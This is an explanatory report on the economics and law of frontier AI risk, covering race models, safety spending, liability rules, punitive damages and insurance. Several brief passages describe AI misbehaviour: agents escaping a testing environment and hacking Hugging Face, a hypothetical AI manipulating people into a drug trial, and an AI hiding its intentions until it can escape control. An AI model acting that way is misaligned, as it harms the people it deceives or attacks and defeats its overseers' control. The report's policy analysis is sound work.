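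Bueno de Mesquita points out that developers in this position may call for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. The two developers in the example at the start also benefit from a large charge, since each got 4 with it and 2 without it.

### When a smaller prize slows the race

The most detailed estimates of what a smaller prize might do come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper models the period between an AI that can automate AI engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each developer also owns something of value besides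 the prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys everything.

Slowing down gives safety research more time. In Gan's main example, three developers race, and each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0825. The total hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the threshold. Another 0.005 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. If one rule set the pace of all three developers to maximise their combined payoff, impatience would be the only reason to hurry, and the threshold would fall to 0.0025.

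| | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize is 75% of the total value at stake | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is 25% | 8% | 49% |
| No reward for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all developers | 0.06% | 6% |

If the developers' other value stays the same, the prize has to fall by two-thirds for its share of their total value to drop from 50% to 25%.

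The type of tax also matters. In Gan's equations, a tax that took the same fraction of everything a developer owned at the end would not change its speed, because it would reduce the reward for winning and the loss from a catastrophe by the same proportion. To slow the developer, a tax would have to fall more heavily on the winner's extra gain. This result depends on Gan's assumption that developers care only about the value of their companies. Someone who also wants to stay alive has something to lose that the government can't tax, so even a flat tax would make racing less attractive compared with safety.

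Gan doesn't calculate a charge on speed, but his equations imply that slowing racing developers to the pace of the common rule would require charging each developer about 2.7% of its value for every month sooner it finished. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its stock-market listing, that is about $40 billion for each month.

Gan chose the 50% research share and the 75% chance of catastrophe as his starting point, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the developers in his model behaved that way, so none of these figures is a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If he starts from 25% instead, the contest explains about 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. (Both are averages, since the answer depends on whether he removes the contest or the uncounted danger first.)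 He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, but his model can't reproduce the race below about 12%. His work is therefore better evidence that the size of the prize matters than of how large its effect is.

In this model, the effect of adding developers depends on whether each one adds to the total danger at a given pace. If the total stays the same, two developers put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50% and four put in 95%. If each new developer adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three developers. Beyond that, the prize is a smaller part of the total value at stake, and each developer may slow down. But there are more of them, and total risk kept rising in Gan's calculations for up to five developers.

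Restraint by one developer has better results here than in the two-developer game. When one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response to a convincing commitment. But Gan finds that when one developer slows down slightly, the others can speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what they own.

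If all developers published their discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, which would also remove the reward for speed. In the model, this slows developers to the pace of the common rule. In practice, they would publish late or withhold some results, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

### When a lever reduces safety spending

Levers can also raise the risk if they take away money that developers would have spent on safety. Suppose two developers each have a budget of 8 and compete for a prize of 24. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on speed. It spends the rest of its budget on safety, where each unit spent is worth 1 to the developer because it makes damage less likely.

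Each developer will spend 6 units on speed and 2 on safety. Spending a seventh unit on speed would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, a gain worth 0.92, which is less than the unit spent. Giving up the sixth unit would lose it 1.09, which is more than the unit saved. If a government takes half the prize, each developer spends 3 on speed and 5 on safety. If the government instead leaves the prize alone and takes 1 from each budget, each developer still spends 6 on speed, because the reward for winning is the same, and its safety spending falls from 2 to 1.

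The example exaggerates, since a poorer developer would normally cut spending on both speed and safety, and a richer one might pay its shareholders instead of its safety researchers. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same problem in a fuller model. Giving each developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival depends on which side of a critical number the number of developers falls. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few developers, because each can put more into both speed and safety. In that case, taking resources away could make AGI arrive later but in a more dangerous form.

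This result is uncomfortable for people who want to discourage developers, because only a few are at the frontier now. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest, so that they have room to work on safety. Whether that would help depends on the critical number, which nobody has measured. It would also mean giving money to some companies whose work worries people. Dziuda also raises the option of a government project that puts safety first, which could encourage private developers to be more careful.

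A minimum requirement for safety spending would stop competition from squeezing it, but developers might respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, when the safety share of computing power rises from 5% to 25%, developers increase their research share from 50% to 75%, because a month of delay then removes less danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. It would be about 4% with the same safety spending and one rule on research for every developer. Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

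A developer could also fund safety by serving customers less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a single developer and finds that moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when the developer reaches each level of capability. But the developer depends on revenue from customers, so a measure that had already reduced that revenue would make this shift harder.

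### How large a charge would be justified

Economists usually recommend a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to other people, which could be very large for AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. On the same basis, a model that gave each of 340 million Americans a one-in-a-million chance of dying would justify a charge of $3.4 billion. The gain from building was $3.5 billion in the first example of the developer's decision, so this charge would almost have stopped that project. Benefits of the model not counted here would reduce the charge, and estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of ten.

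Some developers may delay deployment even without a charge. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that the advantage of being first can make companies deploy too early, but that companies may also wait in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. Charging every company for early deployment would worsen this delay.

The right charge might also change over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced developers pause when their technology is only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once it is further ahead. A charge might therefore have its greatest effect when developers would otherwise stop pausing. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) supports gradual adoption because it lets society learn how dangerous a technology is before using it everywhere. The paper finds that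 faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

A government that sets a charge before an AI is released has to guess how much harm the AI will cause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, considers this problem and finds that compulsory testing isn't enough by itself. But if testing is cheap, combining it with liability for any harm the AI later causes comes close to the best possible result, even when developers can't pay for all the damage.

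## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

People injured by an AI model can sue for compensation under tort law. A court can wait to see how much harm the model does, unlike an official who sets a charge in advance. The damages a developer expects to pay are E in its sum.

Expected damages are the chance of harm, multiplied by the chance that the victims win, multiplied by the amount they collect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and victims who sue have a 50% chance of winning in full. The expected harm is $1 billion, and expected damages are $0.5 billion, plus legal fees. If a new law raises the victims' chance of winning to 90%, expected damages rise to $0.9 billion, though the model is no more dangerous.

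### What a claimant must prove

Every claimant has to show an injury and a causal link to the developer. The rest depends on the rule.

| Rule | What else the claimant must prove | Does reasonable care protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions | Yes |
| Product liability | The AI is a product, and its design, manufacture or warnings were defective | Sometimes, depending on the state and the kind of defect |
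| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and the harm came from that danger | No |

The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask a narrow question in negligence cases. After a road accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that had done the usual testing before a release would therefore probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail.

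Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Suppose releasing a model would earn the developer $0.8 billion and cause an expected $2 billion of harm to outsiders, and a precaution costing $0.2 billion would halve the harm. Under negligence, the developer takes the precaution, owes nothing for the remaining harm and gains $0.6 billion by releasing the model. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining $1 billion of harm and would lose $0.4 billion, so it does not release the model. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980, both rules give people a reason to be careful, but strict liability also gives them a reason to consider whether to do the dangerous thing at all.

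Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think this is conceivable, but say that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also tend not to apply strict liability for such activities to dangerous objects after the maker has sold them. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, leaves its developer's control once it is released.

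Product liability falls between the other two rules. In 2024 most courts did not seem to regard software as a product unless it was part of a physical one, but this may be changing. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Claimants can also sue under several rules at once. One woman is suing xAI over sexualised images its chatbot made of her, alleging negligence, defective design and inadequate warnings, among other things, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

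Van der Merwe and colleagues thought a developer could be liable for negligence if its model wrote a computer worm during testing and the worm escaped and damaged machines around the world. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel where speakers asked the questions a negligence case would raise, including whether OpenAI had isolated and monitored its agents properly and whether it had acted quickly enough.

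Hacking laws are a worse fit because they generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, Dickinson Wright reports. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and is asking a court to stop it from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order would block development directly instead of making it more expensive.

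When a criminal misuses a model, the developer may escape liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. This defence is harder to make for companies that publicly predict misuse, as Anthropic does in its share filing. Developers are also unlikely to get the legal protection that websites have for what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) says it is generally acknowledged that this protection doesn't cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content.

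### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Even strict liability does little to deter harms too large for anyone to pay for. If killing a million people would bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be two million. Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier. He wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI causes harm that the developer can pay for but that could easily have been far worse.

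His example is an AI running a drug trial. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The injured participants can sue, and the defendant can pay them. But the AI has also shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal. A more capable AI with the same flaw might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

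Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year's output for the whole world. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose too that the release has a 1% chance of causing, through the same kind of failure, an incident whose damages the developer could pay. If the court adds $10 billion to the ordinary damages for such an incident, the developer expects to pay an extra 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. It then has the same reason to avoid the risk as if it could pay for the disaster itself. In general, the added award is pH/q, where p is the chance of the disaster, H is the harm it would do and q is the chance of such an incident.

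The same method would have changed the decision in the first example of the developer's calculation, where $5.5 billion of the expected harm from a possible disaster fell on other people. If the chance of a payable incident is 5%, the added award is $5.5 billion divided by 0.05, or $110 billion, which the developer could pay because it owns $500 billion. Its $3.5 billion gain from building becomes a $2 billion loss, so it doesn't build.

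If the developer had already trained the model, it would still gain $8 billion by releasing it. The threat of liability therefore has to be clear before training starts. A legislature can announce a policy in advance, but courts can't, because they decide cases as they arrive.

The incident for which a developer can pay damages must also be related to the disaster. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that the extra damages should be larger when preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. Otherwise a developer could avoid the award by stopping its AI from causing embarrassing incidents, without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

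### Estimating and collecting the award

A jury would have to estimate both probabilities. Raising its estimate of the chance of disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000 would raise the award from $10 billion to $100 billion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He says the jury should ask what risk the developer ought to have seen when it released the model. He also says that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction.

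But bankruptcy limits how far high awards can offset low ones. Suppose half of juries would award $1 billion and half would award $19 billion, so that the average is the correct $10 billion. A developer that can pay only $10 billion will pay $5.5 billion on average, so its incentive to avoid the harm is little more than half as strong as it should be.

The developer's own estimate of the risk matters too. If it puts the chance of having to pay a $10 billion award at 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected cost falls from $100 million to $10 million. The companies that release models most freely may be those that most underestimate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

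Victims also have to prove that the developer caused their injury. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI was involved, and several companies may have modified the model before the thief used it. If victims can prove their case in only one in ten of the incidents that the developer could afford to pay for, the added award must rise from $10 billion to $100 billion to have the same effect.

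The sums also stop being affordable if they include the full value of human life. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines an AI that has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At the usual American figure of $10 million per life, the total is $81 billion. If there is a 1% chance of an incident for which damages can be paid, the award would be $8.1 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's value at its stock-market listing. The $100 trillion disaster gives a more manageable award because that figure amounts to only $12,500 for each person alive.

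A company that can't pay what a court awards is judgment-proof, and the usual remedy is compulsory insurance. Weil says that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and that the largest harm punitive damages can cover is the largest insurable loss multiplied by the number of payable incidents per catastrophe. In the worked example there are 10,000 such incidents per catastrophe, so a $10 billion policy is just enough for a $100 trillion disaster. With only ten, the limit would be $100 billion.

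The most serious weakness of the proposal is that the proposed damages award may have the least effect on the most dangerous models, because an AI clever enough to hide its intentions until it can succeed will cause few incidents beforehand. Weil accepts that if warning incidents turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a plaintiff who won under strict liability wouldn't normally get them. A legislature could change this, but the Constitution limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. A $10 billion award on top of $50 million in compensation would be 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams*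 (2007), the court ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil's award would go further by charging for injuries that never happened.

### Courts and regulators

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should be subsidiary to regulation, and that a government forced to choose between them should probably choose regulation. A lawsuit can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then, so courts are slow to develop clear rules. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because full liability seems unfair. Some harms, such as interference in an election, don't injure any particular person enough to support a claim.

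The delay weakens the incentive even when the victims eventually win. For a developer that discounts future costs by 15% a year, a $10 billion judgment due in five years is equivalent to about $5 billion now. A fast-growing company may also be much richer by the time it has to pay.

Negligence liability can also discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers, because victims could use the resulting documents against them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate, or using strict liability for some risks so that such documents matter less.

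Weil favours liability because he thinks nobody knows what rules would make advanced AI safe. If a developer saw a one-in-a-million chance that its model would cause extinction, Weil would want it to wait perhaps six months for better tools to examine the model. A regulator might not know enough to require the delay, but a developer that expected to pay for the risk would have a reason to wait without being told to.

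In 2024 Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for an actual catastrophe if their safety plans had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to it. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough, and that after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue.

Weil's disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. They agree with him that courts can adapt to new technology and push companies to do more than the rules require, and that an industry would find many courts harder to influence than one agency. Weil accepts safety rules as long as they don't prevent lawsuits.

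Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability could stop useful work, because developers don't collect the full value of the benefits they provide. Weil replies that developers will continue at roughly the same pace unless their expected liability approaches the benefits, but this holds only for benefits that customers pay for.

### Evidence that liability deters

The best evidence comes from other industries, and most of it measures innovation rather than safety. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers with different liability costs in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). At the average level of liability, these costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, apparently because companies worked on safer designs. At very high levels, liability reduced research. A modest increase in E might therefore lead frontier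 developers to do more research, which would be welcome if it went into safety but wouldn't slow them down. (Manufacturers with high liability costs may also differ in ways that the comparison missed.)

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability risk strongly deterred innovation in medical implants. Around 1990, after a maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Suppliers of such materials became much more afraid of lawsuits, and some stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, but the suppliers didn't significantly reduce their own patenting of plastics.

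A frontier developer is in some ways like DuPont, since it supplies a general-purpose input that other companies turn into products. If liability came mainly from one small use, such as medical advice, the developer could stop selling for that use and keep training general models. Liability would be more likely to affect training if it applied to harm from any use of the model, or from training itself, as Weil proposes.

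Liability can also drive companies out of a market. In the mid-1980s, parents filed more than 200 lawsuits a year against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, compared with nine in total from 1978 to 1981. Two of the three American makers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The same multiple of Anthropic's revenue run rate in October 2026 would be about $16 trillion.

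Congress responded in 1986 by restricting lawsuits and setting up a compensation scheme funded by a tax on each dose. Vaccines protect many people besides those who buy them, so their makers earned little profit relative to their large liability. Frontier developers expect much larger profits and would probably take longer to leave the market. The case also suggests that a government may remove liability once that liability begins to stop a product people want.

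The largest payment by a frontier developer so far did not stop it from building and releasing models. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. This was about 30% of its annualized revenue at the time, roughly $5 billion. By the end of October 2026, its revenue had grown so much that $1.5 billion was less than a week's worth. Anthropic continued to train models throughout, and released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same month as the settlement.

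Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was a poor test of whether liability can stop developers from training models. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so Anthropic was paying for having downloaded pirated copies and could avoid the same liability in future by buying books. But the case shows how settlement weakens the threat of liability. The maximum penalty for deliberate copyright infringement is $150,000 per book, which would have come to about $72 billion. Anthropic would have gone bankrupt before paying that in full, so both sides had a reason to agree on a sum it could afford.

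### The law at the end of 2026

The United States had no federal law specifically on liability for AI agents in early November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that companies should pay when their AI agents cause serious damage. The law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as also wanting strict liability.

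The bill Hawley announced with the Democrat Chris Murphy is weaker than that. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This standard is close to negligence. But the bill includes criminal liability, and Murphy has spoken of prison for the heads of AI companies. Prison could deter an executive whose company would be unable to pay damages. At the hearing, Hawley predicted only that developers would pay "a little bit more attention" to how they build and train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

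On 7 October, House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This would help people who never agreed to use the AI and whose losses a developer would otherwise ignore.

Other proposals are based on product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and governments sue over defects, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. A March 2026 draft bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, went further. It would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, and cover financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable",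 victims wouldn't have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

Blackburn's draft would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes made by the provider's AI. Such a contract can't stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it may prevent the customer from recovering its own losses.

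A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It was still in committee in October (Landes, *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*). Congress could override such laws. A September draft by Senate negotiators combines a duty of care for AI companies with a ban on state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). American tort law is mostly state law, so the Senate bill could reduce E overall if the ban's final wording were broad enough to cover ordinary lawsuits.

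In 2026, OpenAI instead supported an Illinois bill that would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. The developer would qualify only if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would remove liability for the largest harms, where developers already pay too small a share of the cost. OpenAI's support suggests that it takes the possibility of such damages seriously.

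The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have helped victims prove fault and causation. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the technology makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Only individuals can claim, so a company hacked by an AI agent would have to rely on other law.

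### Paying for victims' lawsuits

Many victims can't afford to sue a company the size of OpenAI, so some people who want to slow AI down have proposed that a charity pay the victims' legal costs. Early victories could show other lawyers how to win and make AI companies look like a riskier investment. Those effects would raise both E and the cost of capital in the developer's calculation.

A single case could cost millions of dollars and end in a confidential settlement that sets no precedent. Large technology companies have survived billion-dollar lawsuits, so the threat of being sued might deter small companies more than frontier developers. The charity would also have to choose its cases carefully, because developers will spend most on avoiding whatever leads to the largest damages awards, and that could be defamation or copyright infringement rather than anything that might cause a catastrophe.

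## Compulsory and private insurance

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay, and it may not have to pay until years after the decision that caused the harm. Insurance could collect some of the money in advance. An insurer that covers a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion claim must charge about $200 million a year just to meet its expected payments, and the developer pays this premium whether or not anything goes wrong.

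Before insuring a developer, the insurer assesses it, for example by testing its models and asking how it guards them. The policy sets the premium (the regular payment), the most the insurer will pay out, and conditions such as isolating models during tests. The insurer can audit the developer during the year. If it finds careless work, it can raise the premium, refuse to renew the policy, or refuse to pay a claim because the developer broke a condition.

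### When a premium deters

Suppose a precaution costs $60 million a year and cuts the chance of the $20 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%. It lowers the expected harm by $100 million a year, so it is worth taking. The table shows how much of that $100 million the developer itself would save.

| | No insurance | Same premium whatever it does | Premium that falls with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns $5 billion | $25 million | Nothing | $100 million |
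| Developer owns $100 billion | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |

A developer takes a $60 million precaution if doing so saves it more than that. The poorer developer is judgment-proof because it can't lose more than its $5 billion, so it ignores the other three-quarters of the $20 billion harm. Compulsory insurance corrects this, but only if taking the precaution lowers the premium, here from $200 million to $100 million. The richer developer would take the precaution without insurance, but cover at a fixed premium removes its incentive to do so, a problem economists call moral hazard.

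A fixed premium can still discourage the poorer developer from starting a project, because it raises the yearly cost of the risk from $50 million to $200 million. Insurers can also limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the developer. If the richer developer had to pay the first $15 billion of any claim, the precaution would save it $75 million even at a fixed premium, but the poorer developer doesn't have $15 billion to pay.

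Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds, which work like insurance for clean-up costs. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that about 6% of producers immediately left the market. Those that left were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply, but the largest producers, which could already pay for their own damage, pumped as much as before. Frontier developers are more like the large producers, because they could pay for the damage from all but the worst disasters.

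### Which failures insurers can correct

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the fullest study of insurance for frontier developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but didn't fund the study. He argues that insurers can make a company more careful only if something was already making it too careless, and that their success then depends on how hard they work to offset the moral hazard their cover creates.

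He finds little for insurers to add when a product harms the people who buy it, because customers already avoid products that they know are unsafe. There is more scope with rare disasters that hit outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits crimes online. (Insurance doesn't cover harm that the policyholder intends.)

Trout tests whether developers are judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that any company can insure. In 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He judged that OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors for more money.

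Anthropic and OpenAI are now much richer. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock-market listing, according to thezvi, and OpenAI had a similar amount at the end of September. Either could pay $20 billion, but both have promised computing suppliers far more than they hold, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers would compete with victims for the money.

Insurance hardly helps with much larger disasters. In the first example of such a disaster, the developer owned $500 billion and risked causing $6 trillion of harm, so it could pay for about 8.3% of the damage. A $20 billion policy would raise that to 8.7%.

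Trout concludes that developers' inability to pay for accidents is not the main problem insurers could solve, reversing the position he took a year earlier. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

A developer may also take less care because it expects the government to rescue it or look after its victims. Trout thinks this is increasingly plausible, since American administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to security and the economy. But a disaster could turn the government against the industry. He finds that after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response but seem to have received little lasting help.

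He puts more weight on competition. Premiums alone wouldn't change the race, because a developer paying a fair price for its risk faces the same choice between speed and safety as before. But an insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins, so it can hold all of them to a minimum standard. It could also pay for safety research that each developer neglects because rivals would copy the results. Car insurers have done this by funding crash tests.

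Insurers sometimes make things worse. Some have hired lawyers who help clients hide damaging information, and others have asked only for paperwork. Trout expects better results when the clients are a few large companies, the possible losses are huge and the law is clear about who must pay. He therefore recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only. It has to be compulsory because overconfident founders buy too little. Ideally, the cover would come from a single specialised mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer it sets up to cover only itself.

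Most of this case rests on theory, and Trout doesn't estimate how large the improvement would be. The case is also weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic could pay $20 billion themselves, because a policy of that size would relieve them of a loss they would otherwise bear. The insurer's inspections and research would have to more than make up for the developers' weaker incentive to prevent that loss.

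### Nuclear liability insurance

The usual model for compulsory AI insurance is the American nuclear industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of each nuclear power site must buy $500 million of liability cover from a pool of private insurers. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

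If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay this over several years, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A court can add another 5%. Including the first $500 million, the industry's liability is capped at a little over $16 billion. If damages exceeded that, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

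In an $8 billion accident, the insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the reactor owners would pay about $79 million for each reactor they own. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay no more per reactor than the other owners, so the scheme gives that owner little reason to be careful, though it does give the others a reason to watch that owner.

Above the cap, further damage costs the industry nothing. In a $100 billion accident, the contribution for the failed reactor would be about $166 million, less than 0.2% of the damage. The owner would have other reasons to avoid such an accident, since it could lose the reactor and its licence. No US accident has yet reached the cap. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the cover available at the time.

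Trout thinks the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island shows what a mutual can do. Reactor owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer now covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections in setting premiums. But this mutual insures the owners' own plants, which they already have good reason to protect. The private pool was already covering harm to outsiders when the accident happened. In 1975 Congress had also made the owners share large losses, but that hadn't been enough to make them police each other. Fear after the accident and the government's power to close plants may have mattered more than who owned the insurer.

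A similar pool of six frontier developers would give each a much stronger reason to watch the others, because each would pay a sixth of the shared loss instead of a ninety-fifth. It might also make careful developers pay for losses caused by reckless ones.

The cap is harder to defend as a way of discouraging development. Congress introduced it to encourage investment in nuclear power. A $16 billion cap would be about 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing, so it would protect the company from damages it could otherwise be made to pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, nevertheless proposes strict but limited liability for frontier developers, along with compulsory insurance. His plan would raise E, the damages a developer expects to pay, above its level under current law only if the limit were high enough, and a low limit could amount to a subsidy.

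### What insurers will cover in late 2026

Frontier developers can buy only a small part of the cover that these proposals call for. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to unnamed people cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is about two days of its revenue at the late 2026 rate. The company was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself.

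A year later, the reinsurer Munich Re was offering up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. He has an interest in saying that demand is high. Still, Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

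Insurers worry most that many claims could arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers normally offset one customer's bad year with other customers' good ones, which doesn't work if all the customers use the same model.

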